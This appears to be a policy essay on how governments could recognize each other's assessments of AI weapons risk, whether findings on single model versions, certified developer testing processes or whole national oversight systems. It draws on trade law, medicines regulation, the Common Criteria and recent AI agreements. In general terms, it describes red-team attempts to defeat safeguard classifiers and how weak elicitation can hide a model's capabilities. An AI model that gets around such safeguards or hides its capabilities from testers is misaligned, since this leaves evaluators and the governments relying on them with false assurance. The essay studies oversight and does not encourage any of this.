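# What states could recognize in each other's oversight of AI weapons risk: model findings, developer processes or whole national systems

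## What recognition means and the three things it could cover

In international regulation, recognition means that one state accepts another's result instead of doing the work itself. For example, a medicines regulator that recognizes a foreign inspection of a factory does not send its own inspectors. Governments have made such arrangements for medicines, medical devices and many ordinary goods, mostly so that nobody pays for the same check twice.

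Artificial intelligence gives governments a new reason to want such arrangements. The most capable AI models could materially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. Assessing this AI weapons risk for a given model takes specialists, sensitive knowledge and close access to the model, and few governments have all three. A government that lacks any of these has reason to use the work of one that has them all, but it then has to decide exactly what it is accepting.

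A state could accept a *model finding* from a partner state, which is a conclusion about the weapons risk of one identified version of a model under stated test conditions. It could accept a *certified process*, which is a developer's testing and release procedure that an outside body has audited against a standard. Or it could declare *system equivalence*, which is a judgment that the partner state's laws, regulator and practice together protect people as well as its own do.

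### Recognition, reliance and looser forms of cooperation

The most useful definitions come from medicines regulation. In *TRS 1033* (2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) encourages regulators to draw on each other's work and defines two ways of doing so, reliance and recognition. Both definitions also appear in *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition*. Under reliance, an authority may "take into account or give significant weight to" another regulator's work when making its own decision. Under recognition, it routinely accepts the decision of another regulator or other trusted body.

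Whether an arrangement is reliance or recognition depends on who makes the decision. WHO runs a procedure in which regulators, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, receive the full unredacted assessment of a medicine and then have 90 days to make their own decision. This is reliance, even if nearly all of them agree with the assessment. Mexico's regulator accepts marketing authorizations from certain foreign authorities. This is one-way recognition, because the foreign authorities take on no obligation to Mexico in return.

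Usage varies. A document on reliance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF (2026), lists mutual recognition as one of several reliance mechanisms, alongside work-sharing. For weapons risk, the stricter usage, which separates recognition from reliance, is better because a state that relies on a partner's tests can still refuse in a particular case, while a state that has promised recognition can refuse only where the agreement allows it.

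The other distinctions come from the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules and testing. Harmonization means that states adopt the same rules. Under Articles 2.4 and 2.6, members base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and help write those standards. Two states with identical rules can still each require testing by their own laboratories.

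Equivalence means accepting foreign rules that differ from one's own. Under Article 2.7, members must give "positive consideration" to doing so, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the same objectives. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of foreign "conformity assessment", the trade term for checking whether a product meets a requirement, "whenever possible". This applies even where the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives the same assurance. Recognition and harmonization can therefore each happen without the other. Common methods still make it easier to satisfy the accepting state, which is one reason AI institutes put so much work into them.

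Information sharing commits a state to less than recognition does. State A tells state B what it found, and B can ignore it.

### How a weapons-risk assessment works

What B could accept depends on what A produces, so the steps of an assessment matter. No treaty sets these steps, and developers differ in the details but follow broadly the same order.

It begins with a threat scenario: who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and where he or she would get stuck without help. "Could the model help with biological weapons?" is too vague to test. Whether it could get a science graduate with no laboratory training past one particular obstacle is closer to a testable question. Developers write scenarios for their own models, and government institutes write theirs, sometimes with advice from security agencies that know things a company does not. The French evaluation institute, INESIA,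 advises evaluators who are short of time to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.)

Capability tests come next. Testers ask the model expert questions or give it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network. Sometimes they run trials in which one group of people has the model and another has only the internet. These trials directly measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, but they are slow and expensive.

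The difficult part of capability testing is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better prompts, more tools, more computing time or some extra training. A low score can therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did too little elicitation, and B cannot tell which from the score alone. Developers do most capability testing. Government institutes and outside evaluators (companies and non-profits that test models for others) repeat or extend part of it, usually with less time and less access.

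Safeguards are the measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help: trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and limits on who may use the model. In safeguard tests, testers try to get past these measures as an attacker would. They test the whole product as users meet it, rather than the model alone, and the same underlying model can do well in one product and badly in another. AISI notes that the Singapore AI Safety Institute has written about this gap between testing models and testing systems. Again, the developer does most of the work, but institutes and hired specialists also attack the safeguards.

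Somebody then has to compare the results with a threshold, a written statement of how much dangerous capability is too much or calls for stronger safeguards. In many cases the developer wrote the threshold in its own safety policy. The comparison takes judgment, because a score of 60 per cent on a set of virology questions doesn't show whether a real person would get "material help", and two careful teams with the same data may disagree.

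The release decision comes last. The developer generally makes it, unless a law gives a regulator the power to block the release or attach conditions to it. An institute that tested the model may have given advice without having any authority over the decision.

A government institute often covers only part of the sequence, say some capability tests and a few weeks of attacks on the safeguards. For example, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. That is valuable evidence about a capability, but it isn't yet a conclusion about whether the model is acceptable to release. If B wants to accept such a conclusion, somebody in A has to be willing to state one.

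### What state B would sign

Suppose a developer in state A releases a model in January. State A's government institute has tested that version and concluded that it gives no material help towards a biological weapon when its safeguards are on. In April the developer adds tools that let the model run code and search scientific databases for hours at a time. In July the developer replaces the classifier that screens requests. In October it trains the model further and releases the result under the same name with a new version number.

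State B has no team that could repeat A's tests. Its law requires a weapons-risk assessment before a developer may offer a model this capable in B. B's government has to decide whose assessment to accept, and for how long. It would be making a different promise under each option.

| Option | What B would sign | What B stops doing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model finding | "We accept the conclusion of A's institute on the January version, with the tools and safeguards it had when tested." | Testing that version |
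| Certified process | "We accept releases that this developer makes under its audited testing procedure, while the certificate is valid." | Checking each release by this developer |
| System equivalence | "We accept models of this class that A's regulator has allowed, because A's oversight protects as well as ours." | Checking the developers and models under A's oversight |

With a model finding, B knows what it has accepted, but by April the product on sale no longer matches the description. Someone then has to decide whether the new tools are a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier finding may no longer hold. Article 5.2.7 of the WTO agreement covers the similar case for ordinary goods. When a manufacturer alters a product that has already passed, the article limits the new check to what is necessary to establish whether "adequate confidence" still exists. That principle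 is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what is necessary, which is most of the problem for an AI model.

If the developer's process were certified, B could rely on that certification for the April, July and October versions without a new signature, provided the developer followed the procedure each time. But B would have no statement from anyone outside the company about whether the October version is dangerous, because the auditor has checked only how the developer tests. The developer still runs the tests and judges the results itself.

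Under system equivalence, B might never see a document about this model. It would have assessed A's laws, the powers and staff of A's regulator, and A's record of using them, and judged the system as a whole good enough. System equivalence is broader than equivalence in Article 2.7 of the WTO agreement, which concerns the rules. It also covers the regulator, because a state can have excellent rules but too few staff to enforce them. One published proposal would go further and certify whole jurisdictions against an international standard.

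Under all three options, refusing a dangerous model does not fully protect B, because an attacker in a third country can still use it against B. This problem has no real counterpart in medicines, since people in B do not take a dangerous drug that B has refused. B therefore wants an assessment to inform more than its decision on market access. It also wants to know what to warn its hospitals and network operators about, and whether to press A for better safeguards. An agreement that gave B only a yes or no would serve it poorly, even if every yes was correct.

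### Recognizing the tester, and Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Older agreements often name the body that does the testing instead. Under Article 6.1 of the WTO agreement, for example, a state may want to consult about the lasting technical competence of foreign bodies before it accepts their results, and accreditation (a formal check of a laboratory's competence) counts as evidence. The state may also limit acceptance to bodies that the other government has designated. Australia does something similar for medical devices. According to WHO, the certificates it accepts include those from bodies that European regulators have designated.

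In the running example, B would sign a list of laboratories in A and accept what they certify under agreed rules. This has the advantage that a list of laboratories goes out of date more slowly than a description of a model. But it is better seen as a support for the other options than as an alternative to them, because B could know that a laboratory is competent and still not know whether it had enough time with the model, or whether anyone has tested the October version.

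The European Union's AI Act has a clause on this pattern for "notified bodies", the organizations that EU member states designate to check products against EU law. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a body from outside the Union may do the same work if the Union has concluded an agreement with its home country and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". A recital, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* page, links the clause to the Union's commitments under the WTO agreement.

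Under Article 39, the Union would let a foreign body apply European rules, rather than accept a verdict reached under foreign ones. The article is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, a legal category for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment or critical infrastructure. General-purpose AI models, the kind that raise weapons risk, have a separate chapter, so on a plain reading a finding by A's institute about the January version falls outside Article 39. Even for high-risk systems, the European Union acknowledged delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks in its 2026 regulation amending the Act.

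### What governments have agreed by late 2026

Governments already cooperate a good deal on testing. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, for outside evaluators. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, refine elicitation, and keep results comparable when testers use different settings or scoring rules. This is voluntary harmonization of methods. It would help B understand A's report without committing B to accept it.

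The bilateral agreements go back to a memorandum that the US and UK governments signed in 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two institutes would align their scientific approaches, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Neither side promises in the announcement to accept the other's conclusions, and British access to American models has since become disputed.

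The UK–Canada partnership comes closest in its vocabulary. Both governments published the same wording on 13 October 2026, London in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Ottawa in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). It renews an agreement of May 2024 which, as the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) describes it, dealt with secondments, shared computing resources and joint research. The new text has three parts:

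- The two governments will collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".
- They will share more information, with sensitive reporting to go through suitable channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- They will hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and will *explore* staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

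The word "recognition" appears, but it applies to practices, and neither government undertakes to accept the other's finding on any model. If the phrase leads to anything further, it is more likely to be recognition of certified processes than of model findings, because an auditor could check a developer against a standard for good security practice. That is a guess, and the standards do not exist yet.

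Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Three of the leading American developers therefore signed without the American government, which matters for any scheme in which the United States would be state A.

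The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a shared public repository. They commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight, so each state keeps control within its own borders. They also promise to share information about incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

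The publishing commitment is the most useful of these for B because it would at least give B findings in a form it could compare. But the findings that bear most closely on weapons are often sensitive, and the declaration does not cover publishing them. The declaration also contains little that could be enforced. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

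Other recent texts are similar. Australia and the UK aim to share information and best practices for testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Under Australia's memorandum with Canada, as summarized by the Australian Government, the two countries will exchange information on methods, tools and evaluations and do joint research. Norway and the UK will share testing practice and explore other cooperation under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of November 2026. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the security of AI supply chains, in the same month, as reported in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

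None of these published commitments obliges one state to accept another's result on AI weapons risk. They are only the most visible agreements, and intelligence partners do not publish everything they agree to, so a binding clause could exist elsewhere.

The nearest thing to a general duty is the much older one in Article 6.1 of the WTO agreement, to accept foreign test results whenever possible. It would be a weak basis for a claim against B. The agreement applies to products, "including industrial and agricultural products", and it is debatable whether a model used over the internet counts as one. B itself must also be satisfied that A's procedure gives equivalent assurance. Under the preamble, no country should be prevented from taking measures necessary to protect its essential security interests, and measures against weapons risk fit that description closely. Article 6.3 does encourage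 members to be willing to negotiate an agreement on mutual recognition of results when another member asks.

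## The case for recognizing findings on individual models

Recognizing a model finding requires state B to accept less than recognizing a developer's processes or state A's whole national system would. B only has to accept one conclusion about one version of one model, which A's institute reached by tests it can describe. B doesn't have to approve of A's laws or trust the developer.

The main argument for this option is that the risk comes from the model. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen gets it from a particular model with particular tools, however good A's legislation is. The developer's conduct is also an unreliable guide to the model's danger, because a conscientious developer can release a dangerous model by mistake and a careless one can release a model too weak to help anybody. Evidence about the developer or the regulator helps B guess what the next model will be like, but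 it is a poor substitute for testing the current one.

People can also check whether a finding is wrong. Suppose A's institute concludes that the January version can't help a science graduate overcome a particular laboratory obstacle. If a team elsewhere gets that help from the model, the finding is wrong. It is much harder to say what evidence would show that A's whole system falls short of B's. One bad release wouldn't be enough, since good regulators miss things too, and officials could argue about other evidence for years.

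B could check A's assessment with less work than A put into it. B has no team that could repeat everything, but it could hire a few specialists to rerun a sample of the tests. If A's institute doesn't know in advance which tests B will repeat, it has a reason to be careful with all of them. B needs access to the exact version of the model that A tested, so the developer has to keep that version available. B also needs the test material, which is difficult to share because testers keep their best questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the US government's testing institute, withholds its questions for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A would have to share its questions with B in confidence, or B would have to write its own.

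Recognizing findings also has diplomatic advantages. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither the American nor the British institute has power over developers. A partner that insisted on an equivalent regulator would find little to approve in either country, but it could accept the institutes' findings. B can also reject one finding without telling A that its system is bad.

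The case for recognizing findings on individual models is strongest when the findings are adverse. Testers need to succeed only once to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and anyone can look at the record of how they did it. Showing that it can't is harder, because they have to argue that nobody else would have succeeded with more time or better prompts. B could therefore promise to accept A's adverse findings immediately and be more selective about the reassuring ones. B would sometimes restrict a model that its own experts would have allowed, but that seems tolerable for a state with no testers.

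### What a usable finding has to state

If A told B only that it had tested the model and found no serious concerns, B could not use that finding. A finding that another state can recognize needs at least the following.

| The finding states | Why B needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version | Developers can change a model and keep its name |
| Which tools and safeguards were on and which were off | The same model is more useful to an attacker if it can run code, or if nothing screens the requests |
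| The threat scenario | Help that is trivial to a virologist may be decisive for a beginner |
| The elicitation effort: people, time, methods and access | Otherwise B can't tell a weak model from a weak test |
| The comparison group | B must know what the testers measured uplift against |
| The threshold, and the rule for applying it | Two states can agree on the data and disagree on what counts as material help |
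| The uncertainty | A small study can miss a large effect |
| An expiry date, and events that end the finding early | B has to know when it no longer has an answer |

Elicitation is the hardest of these to report because no single number measures it. Hours of work, for example, mean little if the testers were inexperienced. A could usefully report how the model's scores changed as the testers put in more effort. If the scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time, B can't tell how high they would have gone. If the scores had levelled off, B has some reason to think that another month of testing would not have changed the conclusion, although a better method still might.

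For the running example, an invented finding by A's institute could look like this:

> This finding covers model M, version 1.0, as sold on 20 January in the developer's chat product, with the request classifier on and code execution and database search off. The institute asked whether M gives material help to a science graduate with no laboratory training who attempts the laboratory steps for producing a virus. It concludes that M does not in this configuration, and it reaches no conclusion about M with the classifier off. Eight testers spent six weeks on prompting and trying to defeat the classifier, without training the model further, and scores stopped rising in week five. Volunteers worked on a harmless stand-in task, half with M and the internet and half with the internet only. The institute counts help as material if M at least doubles the share of volunteers who succeed, and it answers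 "no" only if the whole 95 per cent interval for that ratio lies below 2. The share who succeeded with M was 1.2 times the share without it, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8. The finding expires on 31 July, or earlier if the developer trains M further, adds tools or replaces the classifier.

This finding lapses in April under the terms of its last line, because the developer adds the tools then. That is the obvious weakness of recognizing findings on individual models, but B at least knows the date on which the finding stopped applying.

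For recognition, the two governments must agree on the threshold, and the rule for applying it, before anyone runs a test. Suppose B accepts all of A's measurements but regards a rise of one half as material. The interval reaches 1.8, so B can't exclude a rise that large, and it refuses the model. B has then relied on A's measurements without recognizing A's finding.

### How computer security certificates work

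Governments already recognize findings on individual products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of technology such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer writes down what its product is supposed to protect against. A laboratory checks those claims, and a national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. The certificate covers a particular version of the product, and separate rules cover later changes.

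Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, some member countries issue these certificates and others only accept them. In one text of the arrangement from the Common Criteria portal, each participant "should recognise" applicable certificates that any issuing participant has authorized. By authorizing a certificate, the issuing member confirms that the evaluation was done professionally and by accepted methods. A buyer in an accepting country therefore doesn't need a second evaluation, and its government doesn't need its own laboratories. B would be in much the same position as a member that only accepts certificates.

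The standard has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the evaluators verified the manufacturer's claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure, as Common Criteria India explains. A finding on an AI model likewise needs to separate what the testers found from how thoroughly they looked. For example, a finding of "no material help" provides much more assurance after six weeks of testing than after two days, even though the conclusion is the same.

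Members used to recognize each other's certificates up to level 4, but a revised arrangement cut this back in September 2014, replacing the one of May 2000. Recognition now covers certificates up to level 2, including those that add requirements for fixing flaws, according to a summary by Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI, *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*). It also covers certificates that follow a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests for one type of product, written by international groups of manufacturers, laboratories and government bodies.

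The change was meant to make certificates from different countries comparable. At the higher levels, much depends on each laboratory's judgment, for instance about how thoroughly to study a product's internal design, so a level 4 certificate could represent different work in different countries. In a 2012 statement of their aims, the members had called for comparable and reproducible results. Two laboratories should reach the same answer when a shared profile prescribes the tests.

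The arrangement shows that governments will accept each other's results on security products, and it has lasted for more than two decades. But its members ended up recognizing the work that depended least on the evaluator's judgment, and assessing a model's weapons risk depends heavily on judgment. No shared test profile exists yet for, say, whether a model can guide a beginner through virus production. The members' experience suggests that states should write one before they promise to recognize anything, and that the first findings they recognize will probably be narrow.

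The arrangement also has a national security exception. A participant may decline to recognize a product's certificate when the product would be used to protect classified information, but "in respect of that application only". The exception is narrow for firewalls, since most buyers have no classified information to protect. But all weapons risk is a national security matter, so the same exception in an AI agreement could cover every finding. The drafters would need a narrower exception, such as a right to refuse a particular finding for stated reasons within a fixed time.

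### How hard a weapons finding is to read

A shared test helps only if both states can agree on what its result means, which is difficult for biological weapons even with a careful experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a fluorescent marker. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

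The researchers' main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). The models made no detectable difference on this measure.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the team estimated the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36 per cent.

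The team therefore also looked at finer measures. After the event, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. From this they estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models probably helped somewhat, but they may have done nothing or more than doubled the chance of success. People with AI models also tended to get further, with a larger share of them than of those without getting through 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

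Suppose that A and B must decide whether these models give material help, which both define as a doubling of success on a typical task. A uses the best estimate. Since 1.42 is below 2, it concludes that the models give no material help. B uses the cautious rule in the specimen, which requires the whole interval to lie below 2. The interval runs up to 2.62, so B can't rule out material help and refuses. Both governments have read the trial correctly but disagree about which way to err when the evidence is thin, so trust between their laboratories would not settle the disagreement.

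They could also disagree about what to count. B might say that progress through the steps is the warning sign, because someone who gets further in eight weeks will finish in sixteen. A could answer that a half-made virus harms nobody and that the researchers had good reason to choose completion as their main measure.

It is also unclear whom the participants represent. They had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist, or a beginner with more practice at prompting, might have got more out of the same models. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

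Even if A and B agreed on all of this, they would not have a finding on an individual model, because participants could switch freely between three developers' products. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also became available to them in August, while the trial was under way. The 1.42 figure therefore applies to the whole set of models available in mid-2025. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and no laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models appears to be public. An institute that ran a trial for each new version would usually finish after the developer had released the next one.

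In practice, a finding on a current model has to rest mostly on quicker tests, such as sets of expert questions. The chemistry test from Scale AI and the US institute has 600 questions, and Scale has already run it on roughly 30 models. The best models answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop. That figure doesn't show how much a beginner would gain, and Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate the help beginners get in a laboratory. So quick tests can keep up with the models, but they measure that help indirectly at best. This is the most serious difficulty for findings on biological weapons, and better drafting won't remove it.

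Cyberattack capability is easier to test. Testers can let the model attack a practice network and record whether it gets in, without volunteers or a laboratory, and B can repeat the test if it has the same network and the same version of the model. The result still doesn't measure the full risk, because a practice network may lack the defenders that a real one has. But the gap between the test and the real threat is much narrower, so states that want to try recognizing model findings should probably begin with cyberattacks.

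### What governments now produce

The US government has the best access to leading models. Its testing institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from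 August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

All this testing is voluntary, and the institute has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This is a practical worry for B because a developer could decline to hand over a model, so the United States could not promise a finding on every important one.

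Forty evaluations would be a useful set of findings if other states could read them. The May announcement gave the number but did not list the models. The institute had published some assessments, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued, but officials had the institute take down its announcement of the May agreements. In November it still was not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The chemistry test is a partial exception, though the company presented the results.

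The executive order creates something close to a model finding. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official writes and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. A foreign government without classified access can see neither the standard nor the reasons for a decision, which is a more basic problem. Even the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August was still not public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

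American findings used to be easier to obtain. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before either was available to the general public, and published joint reports on both. Both governments did the work, so this was not recognition, but joint testing is a sensible way to prepare for it. Each side sees how the other elicits a model's capabilities, where their scores differ and why, and after a few rounds it has grounds to let the other test alone. The memorandum behind those tests remains in place, according to Transformer, although the two institutes now publish on very different terms.

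More of the UK AISI's work is currently public than its American counterpart's. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the developers' reports listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American institute, according to Transformer. AISI's budget is also about eight times that of the US institute, which receives $10 million a year, by Associated Press's figures. Some of the vulnerabilities in those reports are the adverse kind of evidence that B could accept most easily, but a list of them lacks most of what the specimen contains.

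### Anthropic's proposal for a domestic regime

B can recognize findings only if some state regularly produces them for every important model, each with an official conclusion. One detailed proposal for such a regime is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which the developer Anthropic (2026) published in June, mainly with the US federal government in mind.

The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. They would publish the results when they release a model that is materially more capable than their earlier models, or comparably capable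 but with materially weaker safeguards. Every six months, they would also publish a report on the combined risks from all their models.

Each company would regularly engage at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in it because, in Anthropic's words, "self-assessment is not enough". The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the company's most capable models, and assess the risks itself. It would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

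The final element is a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Anthropic is firm that one should exist but presents the ways of doing it only as options. In its version, a government agency reviews the paperwork for specific violations, such as a company skipping a required report or an evaluator lacking independence, time or access. It is also a violation if the company's assessment or the outside evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further covered models until it fixes the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go through the courts.

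Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so it has an interest in rules it can accept. Even so, the proposal would give B much more than it can get today. B would have an outside assessment, done with real access to the models, and a published review. If lawmakers chose agency review, an agency would also have the power to act on a bad result. The framework doesn't oblige the agency to use that power, so B would still have to watch how A responded.

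The framework doesn't fully suit recognition. It doesn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so B would need another source for those. The evaluator's published review covers a six-monthly report on all the company's models, but B needs a conclusion about one version. And one of the optional limits on the agency's power would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Under that limit, if the agency did nothing about the January version, B could conclude that the documents were in order and that neither the company nor the evaluator had reported a significant risk, but not that anyone in A's government had judged the model safe.

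Much of this gap would close if A's law required the evaluator to file a separate finding for each covered version, in a form like the specimen above, and required the agency to adopt each finding or explain in writing why not.

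## The case for recognizing a developer's certified testing process

B can't use a finding on the January version to judge the October one. But the company that makes both will probably have much the same testers, equipment and release rules in October. If an outside auditor has confirmed that the company tests its models well, B has some reason to trust the October tests before anyone has run them. Recognizing companies' testing processes would also give B much less to track than recognizing findings on each model, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and each releases many versions.

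### Why regulate the company

The fullest argument for focusing oversight on the developer comes from a debate about American law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most capable AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

The case begins with the difficulty of defining dangerous models in a statute. Legislators usually go by the amount of computing used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, almost certainly fell below that line, yet it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more computing time to work on an answer, so the training figure alone is a poor guide to what they can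 do.

A law could name the dangerous abilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts don't yet agree on which abilities are dangerous or how to measure them. Discovering such an ability would also bring a developer under the law, which gives developers a reason not to look.

Some risks don't come from any single model. Suppose a developer has a very capable AI agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does. Each might be acceptable alone, but someone could combine them. Or the developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign state steals it and builds a powerful model. Testing the developer's models one at a time would miss both problems.

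Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on how AI is used burden a huge number of ordinary businesses and come too late for dangers that arise in training. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill could have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

A company changes more slowly than its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare such developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whatever its manufacturer does next. Developers are more like banks because they run and alter their AI services continuously.

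Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss foreign regulators, so applying their argument to recognition is an inference. If the risk depends on everything a company does, B would learn something from a judgment on the company that it could not learn from any number of judgments on models. The incentive argument also applies. A developer that would lose B's market after a bad finding has a reason to test gently. Needing a certificate for thorough testing would give it a reason to test hard instead.

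Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, are mainly concerned with whom the law should cover, which is a separate question from what evidence should satisfy a regulator. A law that covers only large companies could still require an outside finding on every model, and they accept that some requirements will concern models. They mention independent auditors as one possible requirement without endorsing it. So their argument gives B a reason to want evidence about the company, but not to give up evidence about the model.

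They also concede that their approach would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread to models far less advanced than the leading ones. B's certificates would then cover the developers with the most money for testing, and B would need another way to oversee the rest.

### What a certificate would cover

No agreed standard exists for certifying how a developer tests for weapons risk. A certificate that B could accept instead of checking each release itself would have to cover at least the following:

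| Part of the process | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Whether they cover each type of weapon and attackers from beginners to experts, and whether the developer revises them when outside specialists point out a gap |
| Test quality | Whether testers get the model with its safeguards off as well as on, with the tools users will have, and whether they stop when scores level off or when the launch date arrives |
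| Staff independence | Who sets the testers' pay and can dismiss them, and whether they can take a concern to the board or to a regulator |
| Release authority | Who can stop a release, whether that person ever has, and who can overrule the decision |
| Handling of changes | Which changes lead to new tests, who decides, and whether the changes left untested really were minor |
| Incident reporting | What the developer must report, how quickly, and to which governments |

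Release authority is hard to verify because a company can give its head of safety the power to stop a launch and then appoint somebody who never uses it. The auditor would need to read the minutes of release decisions, particularly those where the testers had doubts, and talk to the testers without their managers present.

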